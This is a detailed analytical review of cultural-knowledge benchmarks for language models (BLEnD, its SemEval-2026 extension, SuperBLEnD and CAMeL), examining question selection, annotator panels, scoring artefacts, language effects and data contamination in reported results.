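The number of multiple-choice questions can also make BLEnD's coverage look larger than it is. Myung and colleagues' original 52,600 question-answer pairs included about 37,600 multiple-choice questions, and the later release that Tan and colleagues used had about 306,000. But 500 questions in 16 places make at most 8,000 combinations of question and place, so the later release averages at least 38 items per combination, presumably with the same right answer and a different set of wrong ones each time. The extra items help to average out lucky or unlucky sets of options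 but add no new facts about any country.

### How the shared set shrinks

Myung and colleagues drop a question from the multiple-choice set for all 16 places if people in any one of them find it inapplicable. This keeps the questions the same everywhere, but each added place is another chance for a question to be dropped.

As an illustration, suppose that each place independently rejects a fraction $r$ of $N$ questions. With $k$ places, the expected number left is

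$$N(1-r)^k$$

Even a low rejection rate in each place can shrink the shared set considerably. If each place rejects 2% of the 500 questions, or 10 questions, about 72% (362) remain across 16 places. Across 33 places, the size of the 2026 extension, about 51% (257) remain.

Real rejections aren't independent. People in several mostly Muslim places might all reject the same question about alcohol, and the set then loses one question instead of several. If all the places rejected exactly the same 2%, 98% of the questions would remain however many places took part. If no two places rejected the same question, 68% would remain with 16 places and only 34% with 33. One unusual place can also remove many questions. If 15 places reject 2% and the sixteenth rejects 20%, about 59% remain, assuming independent rejections.

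Losing questions makes scores somewhat less precise. For a model that gets about half the questions right, the margin of error from the limited number of questions (at 95% confidence) is roughly 4 points with 500 questions and 6 points with 257. GeoMLAMA has only about 25 distinct prompts per country, which gives a margin of nearly 20 points.

The bigger problem is that people reject questions about customs they don't have, so the set loses questions about festivals, ceremonies and particular school or work arrangements sooner than questions about dinner. As more places are added, the remaining questions are increasingly about things everybody does. Those topics are the easiest to compare, but they leave out much of what makes one place different from another.

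The rule also works only if annotators reject questions that don't apply to their country. The question about Thanksgiving in China, for instance, stayed in the data. An annotator who has seen American films may well answer "turkey" instead of rejecting the question, which makes it look applicable.

An alternative would be to keep every question and compare each pair of places on the questions that apply to both. With a 2% rejection rate, about 480 of the 500 would remain for any pair. But the questions used to compare South Korea with North Korea would differ slightly from those used to compare it with Mexico, so the results wouldn't give a single ranking. This may still be the better choice for a benchmark with 33 or more places.

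### What a fair comparison needs

The details above suggest six requirements for comparing places. BLEnD meets some of them fully, and others in one format only:

| Requirement | Short-answer format | Multiple-choice format |
|---|---|---|
| The same questions everywhere | Yes | Yes |
| Equal numbers of questions | At first, but not once unanswered questions drop out | No |
| Answers from local people | Yes, five per place | Yes, from the same people |
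| Several accepted answers | Yes | No, only the top answer |
| A rule for inapplicable questions | Local people can reject them | One place's rejection removes them everywhere |
| Scoring that works equally well in each language | No | Yes, but only because everything is in English |

BLEnD is very useful despite covering only 16 places because it uses shared questions with local answers, the hardest requirements to add to a benchmark later. A team that has already written separate questions for 50 countries would have to go back to all 50 to make them parallel.

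The same questions can produce different numbers of items in different places, because people sometimes can't answer. In the picture benchmark that Tan and colleagues derived from BLEnD, Northern Nigeria has the fewest items, with 998 in each format. The average is 1,361, and Assam has 1,761. Tan and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the original BLEnD data, in which annotators from Northern Nigeria more often said "I don't know" or declined to answer.

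Assam's number is high for a different reason. Tan and colleagues made up to five items for each distinct answer, so Assam's 1,761 items require at least 353 answers, but there are only 313 templates. Some Assamese questions must therefore have had more than one correct answer in the multiple-choice data, perhaps because of a tie for first place. Averaging over items gives those questions extra weight, so it's safer to score each question first and then average those scores.

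The weakest part of the short-answer format is scoring. Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of the questions in both English and Amharic, but the program wrongly rejects 5% of its right answers in English and 20% in Amharic, because Amharic word endings are harder to strip. The model then scores 57% in English and 48% in Amharic, a nine-point gap caused entirely by the scoring. A later check on Persian found that the program scored a system 18 points lower than people did.

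### The 2024 results

The models that Myung and colleagues tested in 2024 averaged 79.22% on short-answer questions about the United States and 12.18% on those about Ethiopia, each asked in the local language. All of those models are now out of date, and some newer systems get nearly all the original Amharic questions right, possibly because their training data included the answers. The pattern in the old results is still useful because it shows which differences the benchmark can and can't detect.

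The two averages differ by 67 points. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time and the best in the study, was somewhat less uneven, with a gap of 57.34 points between its best and worst places.

The comparison with Ethiopia changes both the country and the language, because the American questions were in English and the Ethiopian ones were in Amharic. A model could score badly on Ethiopia because it has little information about life there, because it reads or writes Amharic poorly, or because the scoring program fails to match its answers, and the score alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

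Asking in English helps to separate a model's lack of information about a place from its weakness in the local language. For places with low-resource languages, such as Ethiopia, models did better in English than in the local language. They evidently had some information about these places that they couldn't express or retrieve in the local language. For places whose languages have more text, models did better in the local language, probably because people write about subjects like Greek school life or Korean office dinners mainly in Greek and Korean, and models learn about them from that text.

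This also helps explain the mixed results from GeoMLAMA, where a country's own language was often not the best one to ask in. The best language depends on how well the model handles it and how much people have written in it about the place. For Hausa in 2024 both were poor, and models handled the language badly enough that asking in English worked better.

Scoring in English isn't perfectly neutral, however, because the program compares the model's English answer with an English translation of what local people wrote. The comparison works better for "banana" than for a dish with no English name, which people may spell in several ways. The checkers add alternative translations and spellings where they think of them, but a model can still use one that they missed.

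The two Koreas provide a cleaner comparison because both sets of questions are in Korean and come from the same templates. GPT-4 still scored 31.63 points higher on South Korea than on North Korea, which a poor command of Korean can't explain. Most of the gap is probably missing knowledge, since South Koreans write a great deal online about their daily lives and very few North Koreans can. Vocabulary may account for some of it. The North and the South use different words for some everyday things, so a correct answer about North Korea that uses the Southern word could be marked wrong unless the answer key lists both. Whatever the cause, a single score for "Korean culture" from a test in Korean would hide a large difference between the two countries.

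Myung and colleagues also reported correlations of 0.93 and 0.98 between short-answer and multiple-choice scores. These suggest that the simpler multiple-choice format ranks places in much the same order. But two tests can rank places in the same order and still disagree about the size of the gaps between places, which is what people usually quote.

Tan and colleagues' results are a good illustration of how much the wording can matter. They gave 12 models that handle both text and images the same facts in more than one form. In the original form, the question names a place and the options are things, such as dishes. In the inverted form, the question names the thing and the options are places. Both forms use text only, in English. The overall averages were almost the same, at 54% and 52%, but the results for individual places moved a lot:

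| Place | Place named, choose the thing | Thing named, choose the place |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 64.9% | 77.4% |
| South Korea | 58.6% | 67.0% |
| Algeria | 50.7% | 36.8% |
| North Korea | 49.5% | 35.5% |
| Ethiopia | 43.8% | 37.5% |

The gap between the two Koreas grew from 9 points to more than 31, although the models and underlying facts were the same. Across all 16 places, the gap between the best and worst scores grew from 22 points to 42. Tan and colleagues suggest that models did slightly worse overall on the inverted questions because most cultural benchmarks use the original form, but that wouldn't explain why the United States gained 12 points. A simpler explanation is that an uncertain model tends to choose a well-known country. When the options are places, this raises scores for the United States and South Korea and lowers them for Algeria and North Korea.

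If that is right, the inverted form measures both knowledge and a bias toward famous places, so the original form measures knowledge better. The bias is still worth measuring, because a model that attributes North Korean habits to South Korea will do so in conversation too. But a single figure for the gap between the Koreas is hard to interpret without knowing which question format produced it.

### What five people can settle

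Each local answer list in BLEnD comes from five people. On average, 3.16 of the five agreed on an answer. That is about as much agreement as one could hope for on questions like what people eat in school canteens, because people in a country such as Mexico or Iran are unlikely to all give the same answer.

A model marked wrong on a multiple-choice question may still agree with somebody in the country. If about three in five people gave the most popular answer, roughly two in five didn't mention it, even with up to three attempts. Using answers from other places as the wrong options reduces this problem, because a Mexican who didn't think of the top answer would probably still recognise it next to three answers from Greece, Assam and Algeria.

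In the short-answer format, the danger is that five people fail to mention something common. If a share $p$ of the population would name a certain food, the chance that none of $n$ annotators names it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If one person in five would name a particular food, the chance that nobody on a panel of five names it is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. For a food that one person in ten would name, the chance is 59%. So a model can easily lose the mark for an ordinary answer because nobody on the panel thought of it.

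"I don't know" replies make this worse, and they were more common in some places than others. When two of the five people can't answer, only three supply the list, and the chance of missing a food that one in five would name rises from 33% to 51%. Northern Nigeria had more of these replies, so it probably has shorter lists than most places as well as fewer usable questions. A model's score there will tend to be too low. But the questions that people couldn't answer at all drop out, and a model may also have found those hard, which would raise its score. The data don't show which effect is larger.

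"I don't know" can be an honest answer rather than a careless one. Someone from Kano may have no idea what office workers across Northern Nigeria usually do after work, especially if the person who wrote the question was thinking of offices in Seoul or London. A high rate of "I don't know" answers may mean that the questions suit a place badly, and pressing people for an answer would hide that.

Myung and colleagues also had people recheck answers that the program had marked wrong. The study describes a sample of 120 wrong answers, but the percentages published for each place imply 120 per place rather than 120 in all. The reviewers judged many of these answers acceptable, as one would expect when five people wrote the answer lists in a few words each. The short-answer scores from 2024 therefore underestimate what the models knew.

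There is no reason to expect the underestimate to be equal everywhere, since "I don't know" rates vary and so does the quality of word-matching tools across the 13 languages. An uneven underestimate could distort comparisons between places. It can't account for most of the difference between 79% and 12%, but it could easily account for five or ten points between two places in the middle of the table, so rankings there are not very reliable.

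Adding the missing acceptable answers to the key would help, but local reviewers would have to do this for every place. It would also favour the models whose answers the reviewers saw, since a newer model with a different but equally good answer would still be marked wrong. Asking 15 or 20 people instead of five would avoid that problem. With 15 people, the chance of missing a food that one in five would name falls to under 4%.

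## Extending BLEnD to 33 language-culture pairs

SemEval is a yearly series of competitions in which research teams test their systems on the same data. For Task 7 of the 2026 edition, Ousidhoum and colleagues asked people in 15 new places BLEnD's 500 questions. Each panel still had about five people, so the answer lists have the same weaknesses, but the questions now have answers from nearly twice as many places.

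| Part of the world | New places, with the languages of each |
|---|---|
| Africa | Egypt (Arabic), Morocco (Arabic) |
| Asia | Japan (Japanese), the Philippines (Tagalog), Saudi Arabia (Arabic), Singapore (English, Malay, Mandarin, Tamil), Sri Lanka (Tamil), Taiwan (Mandarin) |
| Europe | Basque Country (Basque), Bulgaria (Bulgarian), France (French), Ireland (Irish), Sweden (Swedish) |
| Oceania | Australia (English) |
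| South America | Ecuador (Spanish) |

The official count is 33 language-culture pairs, 17 of them new, but the paper lists 34, including 18 new ones. The uncounted pair is probably Singaporean English, which the organisers may have regarded as the English version of Singapore's questions rather than a separate pair.

The 34 pairs come from 31 places in 29 countries, counting Taiwan. Singapore alone supplies four of the pairs. Some countries have answers from only one language group. Sri Lanka's answers come from Tamil speakers, although most Sri Lankans speak Sinhala, and Ireland's come from native speakers of Irish, who are a small minority there.

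The extension does little to fill the biggest gaps that the 2026 audit found. It still has no data from former Soviet Central Asia, the Caribbean, the Pacific islands, Middle Africa or Southern Africa. Both new African places are in the north, so Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria remain the only ones south of the Sahara. Ecuador is the only place covered in South America, and Assam is still the only one in India. Ousidhoum and colleagues describe the languages as predominantly low-resource, but 18 of the 34 pairs are in Arabic, English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin or Spanish. The description is accurate only if regional varieties such as Moroccan Arabic count as separate languages.

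### What a language lead did

Each new pair had a language lead, an academic who was a native speaker of the language and proficient in English. The lead recruited the annotators and checked that their answers addressed the questions. Annotators also listed alternative forms of the same answer. For durian, they might list "durén", "duren" and "buah duren" (durian fruit). A translation tool then translated the answers into English, and a native speaker corrected the translations.

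These decisions affect the scores. If the team for one place lists every spelling and synonym of an answer and the team for another lists only a few, a model will score higher on the first place even if its answers for both are equally accurate. All the teams followed the same guidelines, but their lists may still differ in length.

For most of the new pairs, the organisers translated the questions from English. For Australia, Ecuador and the three Arabic-speaking countries, they adapted existing questions in English, Spanish or Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety that Arab countries share. Adapting questions is quick, but it suits some of these countries better than others. In daily life, Moroccans mostly speak Darija, which differs a lot from Modern Standard Arabic and has no fixed spelling, so a Moroccan's word for a snack may not match the one a model produces.

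### Questions from the first 16 places

People in the new places could answer questions or mark them as inapplicable, but they couldn't add their own. For example, Australians might have wanted to ask how families get a house ready for bushfire season. If nobody in the first 16 places wrote that question, a model loses no marks for not knowing the answer.

The original builders removed questions that made sense in only one country, so the first 16 places lack questions about what is unique to them too. But people there could still propose topics that several places share. Sri Lanka and Singapore both have Tamil communities that celebrate Pongal, a harvest festival, but none of the original 16 places had Tamil-speaking annotators, so the question writers had little reason to ask what people cook for it.

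*DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) quotes a multiple-choice question about the sport that men in Ireland most like to watch. The options are baseball, basketball, cricket and football, and the answer is football. A model can get this right just by knowing that the other three sports are more popular elsewhere. An Irish question writer might have asked about hurling or Gaelic football, and a model would have needed to know something about Ireland to answer.

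Reusing the questions saves work because people in every place must answer each parallel question. The extension needed five people to answer 500 questions for each of 18 pairs, or about 45,000 responses. If each of the 15 new places had added 30 questions of its own, 450 in all, five people in each of the 31 places would have had to answer all of them to keep the whole set parallel. That would have taken another 69,750 responses, more than the extension itself, and some would have had to be collected in Ethiopia, Assam and the other original places.

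Reusing the old questions is therefore reasonable if the aim is to compare places. But a score for Ireland then measures how well a model knows Irish answers to questions that people elsewhere chose. As a compromise, people in each new place could write 30 questions to be answered only there and scored separately. This would take only 2,250 responses. The separate scores couldn't be compared between places, but they would show whether a model that does well on the shared questions about Ireland also does well on the questions Irish people would ask.

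### How GPT-4.1 did on the new places

As a baseline, Ousidhoum and colleagues gave the questions to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, with only a simple instruction. The model is well out of date, but it has the advantage of predating the published answers for the new places. It averaged 59.5% on short answers across 31 sets of questions, including four for Singapore, and 92.69% on multiple choice across 14 places, with Taiwan missing.

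The results for nine of the new places show how much the format and the language matter:

| Place | Short answers, local language | Short answers, English | Multiple choice, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 78.6% | 67.4% | 97.39% |
| Japan | 66.4% | 54.0% | 89.02% |
| Egypt | 64.6% | 58.2% | 94.29% |
| Sweden | 61.6% | 59.0% | 92.39% |
| Bulgaria | 60.2% | 57.0% | 99.23% |
| Ecuador | 53.2% | 61.2% | 99.18% |
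| Basque Country | 46.0% | 53.6% | 93.21% |
| Ireland | 41.0% | 60.0% | 91.12% |
| Morocco | 31.2% | 43.4% | 84.90% |

Apart from Singapore and Australia, every new place has short-answer scores in both English and one local language. GPT-4.1 did better in the local language for eight of these 13 places and worse for Sri Lanka and the four at the bottom of the table. This mostly fits the 2024 finding that the local language helps when models have plenty of text in it. Ecuador is the exception, because GPT-4.1 did worse in Spanish there even though it handles the language well. The way it phrased its answers may be the reason, since Qwen3 and several competing systems did better in Spanish than in English.

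Ireland has the largest gap between its English and local-language scores, at 19 points. Most of it seems to come from the Irish language rather than from missing knowledge about Ireland. The LocuPrompt team had its system answer in English and then translated the answers into Irish. It scored 48.8% in Irish and 52% in English, a gap of about 3 points. With the same method, its Basque score was slightly higher than its English one. The method did badly for Taiwan, where LocuPrompt scored 51.2% in English and 29.2% in Mandarin.

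Even in English, GPT-4.1 scores only 43.4% on Morocco, its lowest English score for any of the new places, so better Arabic alone wouldn't fix the problem. Either the model has less knowledge of Morocco than of Egypt, or the Moroccan answer lists are stricter. Missing knowledge is probably part of the explanation, because Morocco also has the lowest multiple-choice score in the table, and the length of the answer list hardly matters in that format.

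Tamil allows a comparison like the one between the two Koreas. GPT-4.1 scored 65.2% on Tamil questions about Singapore and 38.6% on those about Sri Lanka. Since both sets are in the same language, a poor command of Tamil can't explain the 27-point gap. Singaporeans write a lot about their daily lives in English, and the model can probably draw on that when it answers in Tamil.

But the Singapore scores also look suspiciously high. In English, GPT-4.1 scored 85.2% on Singapore, compared with 80.2% on the United States and 77.4% on the United Kingdom in the 2024 data. Longer or more generous answer lists for Singapore seem a likelier explanation than better knowledge of Singaporean culture. If so, differences of five or ten points between places may have more to do with who compiled the lists than with the model.

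### What each format can still distinguish

The best systems have little room left to improve on the multiple-choice questions. The winning team, GUIR, had three copies of a language model debate the questions that earlier steps had left in doubt. It averaged 94.81% on the new places, only 2 points above GPT-4.1. In some places the differences are only a few questions. The published percentages imply 307 multiple-choice questions for France, so GUIR's lead there, 98.70% to 97.39%, is four questions.

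The format can still separate weak systems from strong ones. *Simorgh at SemEval-2026 task 7* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) reports an average of 77.02% on the new places, using a compressed version of a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B. The format can also show which places remain hard. *chengtang at SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Tang, Meng and Jin, 2026) reports 96.35% overall from combining GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but still serious trouble with Morocco and Japan. *uir-cis-7 at SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) found that models sometimes assumed progressive Western norms in traditional settings. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so scores on this format probably have even less room to rise now.

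Models have much more room to improve on short-answer questions. GPT-4.1's scores range from 31.2% to 85.2%, and the best competing system also averaged 59.5%. The organisers don't report what a local person outside the panel would score, but that person wouldn't get 100% either. For example, a sixth Bulgarian may well name a breakfast that none of the first five did. Asking one more person in each place would show how much of the roughly 40-point shortfall from a perfect score is due to gaps in the models' knowledge.

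Which places are hard also depends on the format. In English short answers, GPT-4.1 scored 72% on Australia and 57% on Bulgaria. In multiple choice, it did better on Bulgaria, with 99.23% to Australia's 90.25%. Across the 14 places, the correlation between GUIR's multiple-choice and English short-answer scores is only about 0.2, whereas Myung and colleagues found correlations of 0.93 and 0.98 in 2024. Part of the drop occurs because all the multiple-choice scores are above 87%, which leaves little room for places to differ. Still, multiple-choice results are no longer a safe substitute for short answers when comparing places.

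### Near-perfect scores on the 2024 questions

The competition included the original 16 places as well as the new ones, and some systems did very well on the old data. The short-answer winner, the team king001, scored 100% on China and 97.8% on Ethiopia. *king001 at SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Jin, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks up passages about a region and gives them to GPT-5.2, which writes a short answer.

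These are the average short-answer scores of three teams, worked out from the published results for each place and language:

| Team | 2024 places | New places |
|---|---|---|
| king001 | 98.6% | 59.5% |
| GUIR | 56.6% | 54.4% |
| K-NLPers | 56.4% | 55.1% |

The new places are evidently not much harder, because the other two teams each scored about the same on the old and new places. Only king001 did worse on the new ones, by 39 points. Its official total of 78.77% is a plain average of all 61 scores, old and new, so it doesn't show this drop. Jin and colleagues' system only tied with GPT-4.1 on the new places, though they take the total as proof of outstanding accuracy across cultures.

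Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect contamination, and think it plausible that GPT-5 and Gemini had trained on the public 2024 data. The old answers may also have been in the passages the system retrieved. That would explain why king001 scored exactly 97.8% on Ethiopia in both Amharic and English, while its score on Ireland was more than 10 points lower in Irish than in English. It would also explain why a second team, qinchihongye, matched king001's scores exactly for China, Greece, Assam and Northern Nigeria. No published evidence settles which explanation is right, but under either one, scores on the 2024 data are weak evidence of the system's knowledge.

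The questions that king001 missed may have had no accepted answer. Its lowest scores, around 94%, were for Northern Nigeria, where annotators most often said they didn't know. The short-answer scores are all multiples of 0.2, as they would be if all 500 questions counted, including any without a usable answer. If they did all count, no system could reach 100% for Northern Nigeria, and the maximum score would also be lower for new places with many inapplicable questions.

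The multiple-choice results show a weaker version of the same pattern. GPT-4.1 averaged 87.85% on the 2024 places and 92.69% on the new ones, and several competing systems also did 4 or 5 points better on the new places. GUIR did nearly 4 points worse on them, and its lead over GPT-4.1 fell from almost 11 points to 2. GUIR's drop could be due to contamination, but the team may also have tuned its system on the old questions, which the rules allowed teams to use for validation.

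The new data will soon have the same problem, because the organisers have put it online and developers may include it in the training data of later models. A high score from a model released in late 2026 would therefore need checking against unpublished questions.

### The Persian check

GUIR also had people judge its short answers about Iran in Persian, and they rated the system 18 percentage points higher than the automatic scorer did. Reducing Persian words to a common form is difficult because writers can attach a plural ending directly to a noun or separate the two with a space or a narrower half-space, and a program has to recognise all three forms.

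The 18-point error comes from one system in one language, so it doesn't justify adding 18 points to every score. But it is larger than most of the gaps between places, and larger than the 12-point gap between GPT-4.1's Arabic and English scores for Morocco. Arabic is also a language in which words take many forms. Without a similar check in Arabic and English, nobody can say how much of the Moroccan gap comes from the model.

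In any language, a short-answer score depends partly on how briefly the model writes. Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues asked a model for a popular snack at an amusement park in Azerbaijan. With a plain instruction, it answered with the name of a pastry, *samsa*. Told to answer for someone living in Azerbaijan, it wrote a whole sentence about *pakhlava*, a different pastry. The sentence is plausible but less likely to match an answer on the list. Across several models, the instruction that mentioned the place tended to help with multiple choice and often hurt with short answers.

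### GaoYao: the same templates for 34 places

*The GaoYao Benchmark* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended BLEnD in another way. It came out in April 2026 and contains tests in areas such as translation, mathematics and culture. It is advertised as covering 26 languages and 51 nations or areas, but its everyday cultural questions, in a part called SuperBLEnD, cover only 34 places. Sixteen of these places and their answers come from the original BLEnD, and 18 places are new.

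The paper shows the places on a map without listing the new ones, though its examples include questions about Germany and Malaysia. The rest can't be inferred from the languages in GaoYao. It has tests in Swahili and Yoruba, for instance, but SuperBLEnD's questions are in English, and a Swahili reading test doesn't mean anyone surveyed Kenyans or Tanzanians about their food.

The construction differs from the SemEval extension in several ways:

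| | SemEval extension | SuperBLEnD |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | All 500 | A selection that leaves out questions that don't apply everywhere or are sensitive somewhere |
| Panel in each new place | At least five people | Three language professionals |
| Formats | Short answers and multiple choice | Multiple choice |
| Correct options | The most popular answer | Every answer that passed the checks |
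| Wrong options | Answers from other places | Answers from other places, plus some from a language model |
| Wording | Close to the original | Reworded by a language model |

The selection makes the questions easier to compare but moves them even further toward things everybody does. The smaller panel is also more likely to miss a common answer. Accepting every verified answer partly compensates for this, because a less common answer can also be the correct option. For example, beer and carbonated drinks are both accepted answers to what young Malaysians drink at nightclubs, so the checkers made sure that "Pepsi" never appeared as a wrong option next to "beer".

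The checkers discarded about 41% of the raw data. Much of it may have been duplicates, such as "Mum" and "Mother", so the figure isn't an error rate. Some answers were mistakes, however. Asked where German mothers recover after giving birth, somebody wrote *Wochenbett*, which is the period after a birth, not a place.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues compared the original multiple-choice questions with their own version for the 16 places that both cover:

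| Model | BLEnD | SuperBLEnD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 78.45% | 70.38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.57% | 68.06% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.06% | 57.25% |

The small Qwen model beat another Qwen model with about 30 times as many parameters on the original questions, but fell well behind it on SuperBLEnD. Liu, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the old format let models take shortcuts, such as matching keywords, and that the new version requires real cultural understanding.

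They are probably right about the shortcuts, but the comparison doesn't establish the second point. The new version has different wrong options and more elaborate wording, and a small model may score lower because the sentences are more complex. Rewording also makes a memorised question harder to recognise, so some of the drop could come from models losing the benefit of contamination. Testing the new options with the old wording would help to separate these explanations.

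The published results are also of limited use for comparing places because they give scores by task and language, not by place. Readers can't combine them with the SemEval results either. GPT-5-chat scored 78.45% on the original questions here, while the older GPT-4.1 scored 87.85% on the same 16 places in the SemEval competition. The newer model is unlikely to be less accurate about daily life in those places, so the difference probably comes from the choice of questions and how each team ran the test.

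## CAMeL: comparing Arab and Western culture within Arabic

Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) built CAMeL to test whether language models lean toward Western culture even when they work in Arabic. It uses Arabic sentences with a gap rather than questions, along with long lists of names, foods, places and other things that could fill the gap. It measures which of these a model gives a higher probability. The title of their paper, *Having Beer after Prayer?*, refers to models that bring up alcohol in response to an Arabic sentence about Islamic prayer.

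BLEnD includes questions that name Algeria, and its extension includes questions that name Egypt, Morocco and Saudi Arabia. CAMeL's sentences are usually no more specific than "Arab", and many contain no cultural hint.

### Sentences with a gap

The sentences come from posts on X. The team searched for posts that mentioned something Arab, such as a dish, city or author, replaced the mention with a blank, and kept the posts where only something Arab would fit. In one, the writer boasts about Arab cooking and then says what they made today. There are 250 of these sentences, about 69% in Arabic dialects and the rest in Modern Standard Arabic. Another 378 sentences are neutral, so either an Arab or a Western answer would fit. For example, a complaint about having just eaten the worst thing imaginable could refer to couscous or lasagne.

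The team collected 20,368 entries of eight types to fill the blanks. Most came from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. For types that Wikidata covered poorly, the team searched Arabic web pages for phrases like "sister named" and picked out the words that followed. Two native Arabic-speaking students sorted the results into Arab, Western and other, and nearly always agreed.

| Type | Arab entries | Western entries |
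|---|---|---|
| Places | 1,061 | 11,436 |
| Mosques and churches | 1,527 | 901 |
| Football clubs | 1,270 | 1,230 |
| Personal names | 877 | 656 |
| Dishes | 326 | 251 |
| Authors | 218 | 353 |
| Clothing | 73 | 46 |
| Drinks | 54 | 88 |

### The Cultural Bias Score

The main measure compares every Arab entry with every Western entry of the same type, in the same sentence. With $N$ Arab entries $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and $M$ Western entries $b_1, \dots, b_M$, the score for a sentence $t$ is

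$$\text{CBS}(t) = 100 \times \frac{\text{number of pairs } (a_i, b_j) \text{ with } P(b_j \mid t) > P(a_i \mid t)}{NM}$$

Here $P(b_j \mid t)$ is the probability the model gives to $b_j$ as the missing item. The numerator is the number of pairs in which the Western entry is more probable.

For example, in the sentence about Arab cooking, the model might give the Arab dishes kabsa and maqluba probabilities of 0.010 and 0.004, and the Western dishes lasagne and ravioli probabilities of 0.006 and 0.002.

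| | Against kabsa (0.010) | Against maqluba (0.004) |
|---|---|---|
| Lasagne (0.006) | 0 | 1 |
| Ravioli (0.002) | 0 | 0 |

The Western dish wins one of the four comparisons, so the score is 25%. In the actual test, Naous and colleagues drew 50 Arab and 50 Western entries at random, giving 2,500 comparisons per sentence, and then averaged the scores across sentences. They repeated the procedure five times.

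The score measures how the model ranks the whole list, which can differ a lot from what it writes. The model in this example scores 25% even though its most likely dish is kabsa, so a user would probably never see the lasagne. Conversely, if a model rates one of 50 Western dishes as more likely than every Arab dish and the other 49 as less likely than every Arab dish, it scores only 2%, but its most likely answer is Western.

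Calculating the score also requires access to the model's probabilities. OpenAI didn't provide these for GPT-4, so the team couldn't score the strongest model in the study. The same problem arises with any chatbot that returns only text.

### What the models of 2023 and 2024 did

A model that follows the context should score close to zero on sentences that call for something Arab. The models tested, all now long out of date, averaged roughly 40 to 60%. Even those trained only on Arabic text did little better. Naous and colleagues conclude that the models prefer Western entries despite the Arab context.

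That isn't quite what the numbers show, because a model that ranked the entries at random would score 50%. The neutral sentences help to interpret the results:

| Model | Arab context | Neutral context |
|---|---|---|
| AraBERT (large), Arabic only | 48.2% | 49.3% |
| CAMeLBERT, Arabic only | 57.1% | 60.3% |
| JAIS, Arabic and English | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| XLM-R (large), multilingual | 54.0% | 55.8% |
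| GPT-3.5, multilingual | 62.5% | 60.9% |
| BLOOM, multilingual | 63.5% | 61.7% |

The team scored 22 versions of these and other models. The Arab context never lowered the average by much more than 3 points, and it raised the average slightly for five versions. GPT-3.5 and BLOOM favored Western entries, but they did so regardless of what the sentence was about. The more general failure was that the context hardly affected the models. Putting the word "Arab" in front of the sentence had little effect, but giving a few examples of Arab entries helped most models.

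Some of the more extreme results may be due mostly to how names are scored rather than to culture. XLM-R rated churches as more likely than mosques in 84% of comparisons, in sentences about topics such as Ramadan prayers. Models break long names into pieces, and the team averaged the probabilities of the pieces. The later pieces of a long name are often easy to predict from the earlier ones, which can raise the average. GeoMLAMA corrected for some of this by subtracting each answer's score in a sentence without the country's name. The Cultural Bias Score doesn't, so the difference between the two columns is more informative than either column alone.

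Two further tests put Arab and Western entries into the same sentences and compared how well models handled them. In the first, named entity recognition, models had to find the names in a text. They scored up to 20 F1 points higher on Western place names than on Arab ones, and around 5 points higher on Western people's names. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and counts both missed names and false alarms. In the second test, models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, and nearly all of them wrongly judged sentences as negative more often when the entries were Arab than when they were Western.

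The last test required only text, so it could include GPT-4. The team prompted models in Arabic to write a story about a character with a given name, and compared the adjectives in stories about Arab and Western characters. They used the odds ratio, the odds of an adjective appearing in the Western stories divided by its odds in the Arab ones. If "poor" made up 1% of the adjectives in Western stories and 2% in Arab ones, the ratio would be about 0.5. Stories about Arab men had more words for poverty and tradition, and often began with the character being born into a poor and modest family. Stories about Western men more often had "wealthy" and words for likeable people. Stories about Arab women also had more words for poverty and tradition, but wealth was not a regular theme in stories about Western women. The team inspected only the 50 adjectives at each extreme, so these are the sharpest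 contrasts and don't show what a typical story was like.

### Arabic Wikipedia as a source of Western content

To find out where the leaning might come from, Naous and colleagues built very simple models from six collections of Arabic text that developers use for training. Each model was based on counts of four-word sequences in one collection, and the team calculated its Cultural Bias Score. Arabic Wikipedia was the most Western-centred, followed by international news and then general web pages, while local newspapers and tweets were the least. The team explains this by saying that much of Arabic Wikipedia is about Western subjects and that many Arabic web pages are machine translations.

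This is plausible, and it matters because developers tend to treat Wikipedia as high-quality text. But the test put Wikipedia at somewhat of a disadvantage. The lists of places, authors and football clubs come from Wikidata, where an entry tends to have an Arabic label if Arabic Wikipedia has an article about it. Arabic Wikipedia is therefore bound to mention thousands of the Western towns on the list, most of which would not come up in a local newspaper. The test sentences are tweets, which also favors the collection of tweets. The ranking is decent evidence that Wikipedia needs balancing with other sources, but a list of places from an atlas might have produced smaller differences.

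### Two blocs

CAMeL treats the Arab world as one unit and the West as another, so it accepts a Moroccan dish as readily as a Kuwaiti one in a sentence by a Kuwaiti. The team acknowledges this and leaves finer distinctions to later work. The division by religion is cruder still, since CAMeL counts every mosque as Arab and every church as Western. A model that put a Coptic church into an Egyptian's sentence would be marked as favoring Western culture, even though Egypt and Lebanon have had churches for far longer than most of Europe.

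The list of places is also uneven, with about 9,500 entries from North America, 1,500 from Europe and 1,000 from the Arab world, which has more people than the United States and Canada together. This imbalance doesn't directly raise the score, because the team drew equal numbers of Arab and Western places. But about 86% of the Western places drawn would be North American, so this part of the test largely compares Arab cities with North American ones.

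Despite these flaws, CAMeL shows how a model behaves when the prompt doesn't name a country, which BLEnD can't. Every BLEnD question names the country it is about, but people rarely do that when they talk to a chatbot. They write in Arabic, mention prayer or their mother's cooking, and expect the model to infer the culture. CAMeL's neutral sentences show what a model defaults to without such cues, and its stories show which details the model adds unprompted. A model could answer every BLEnD question about Algeria correctly and still write most of its Arab characters as having grown up poor.

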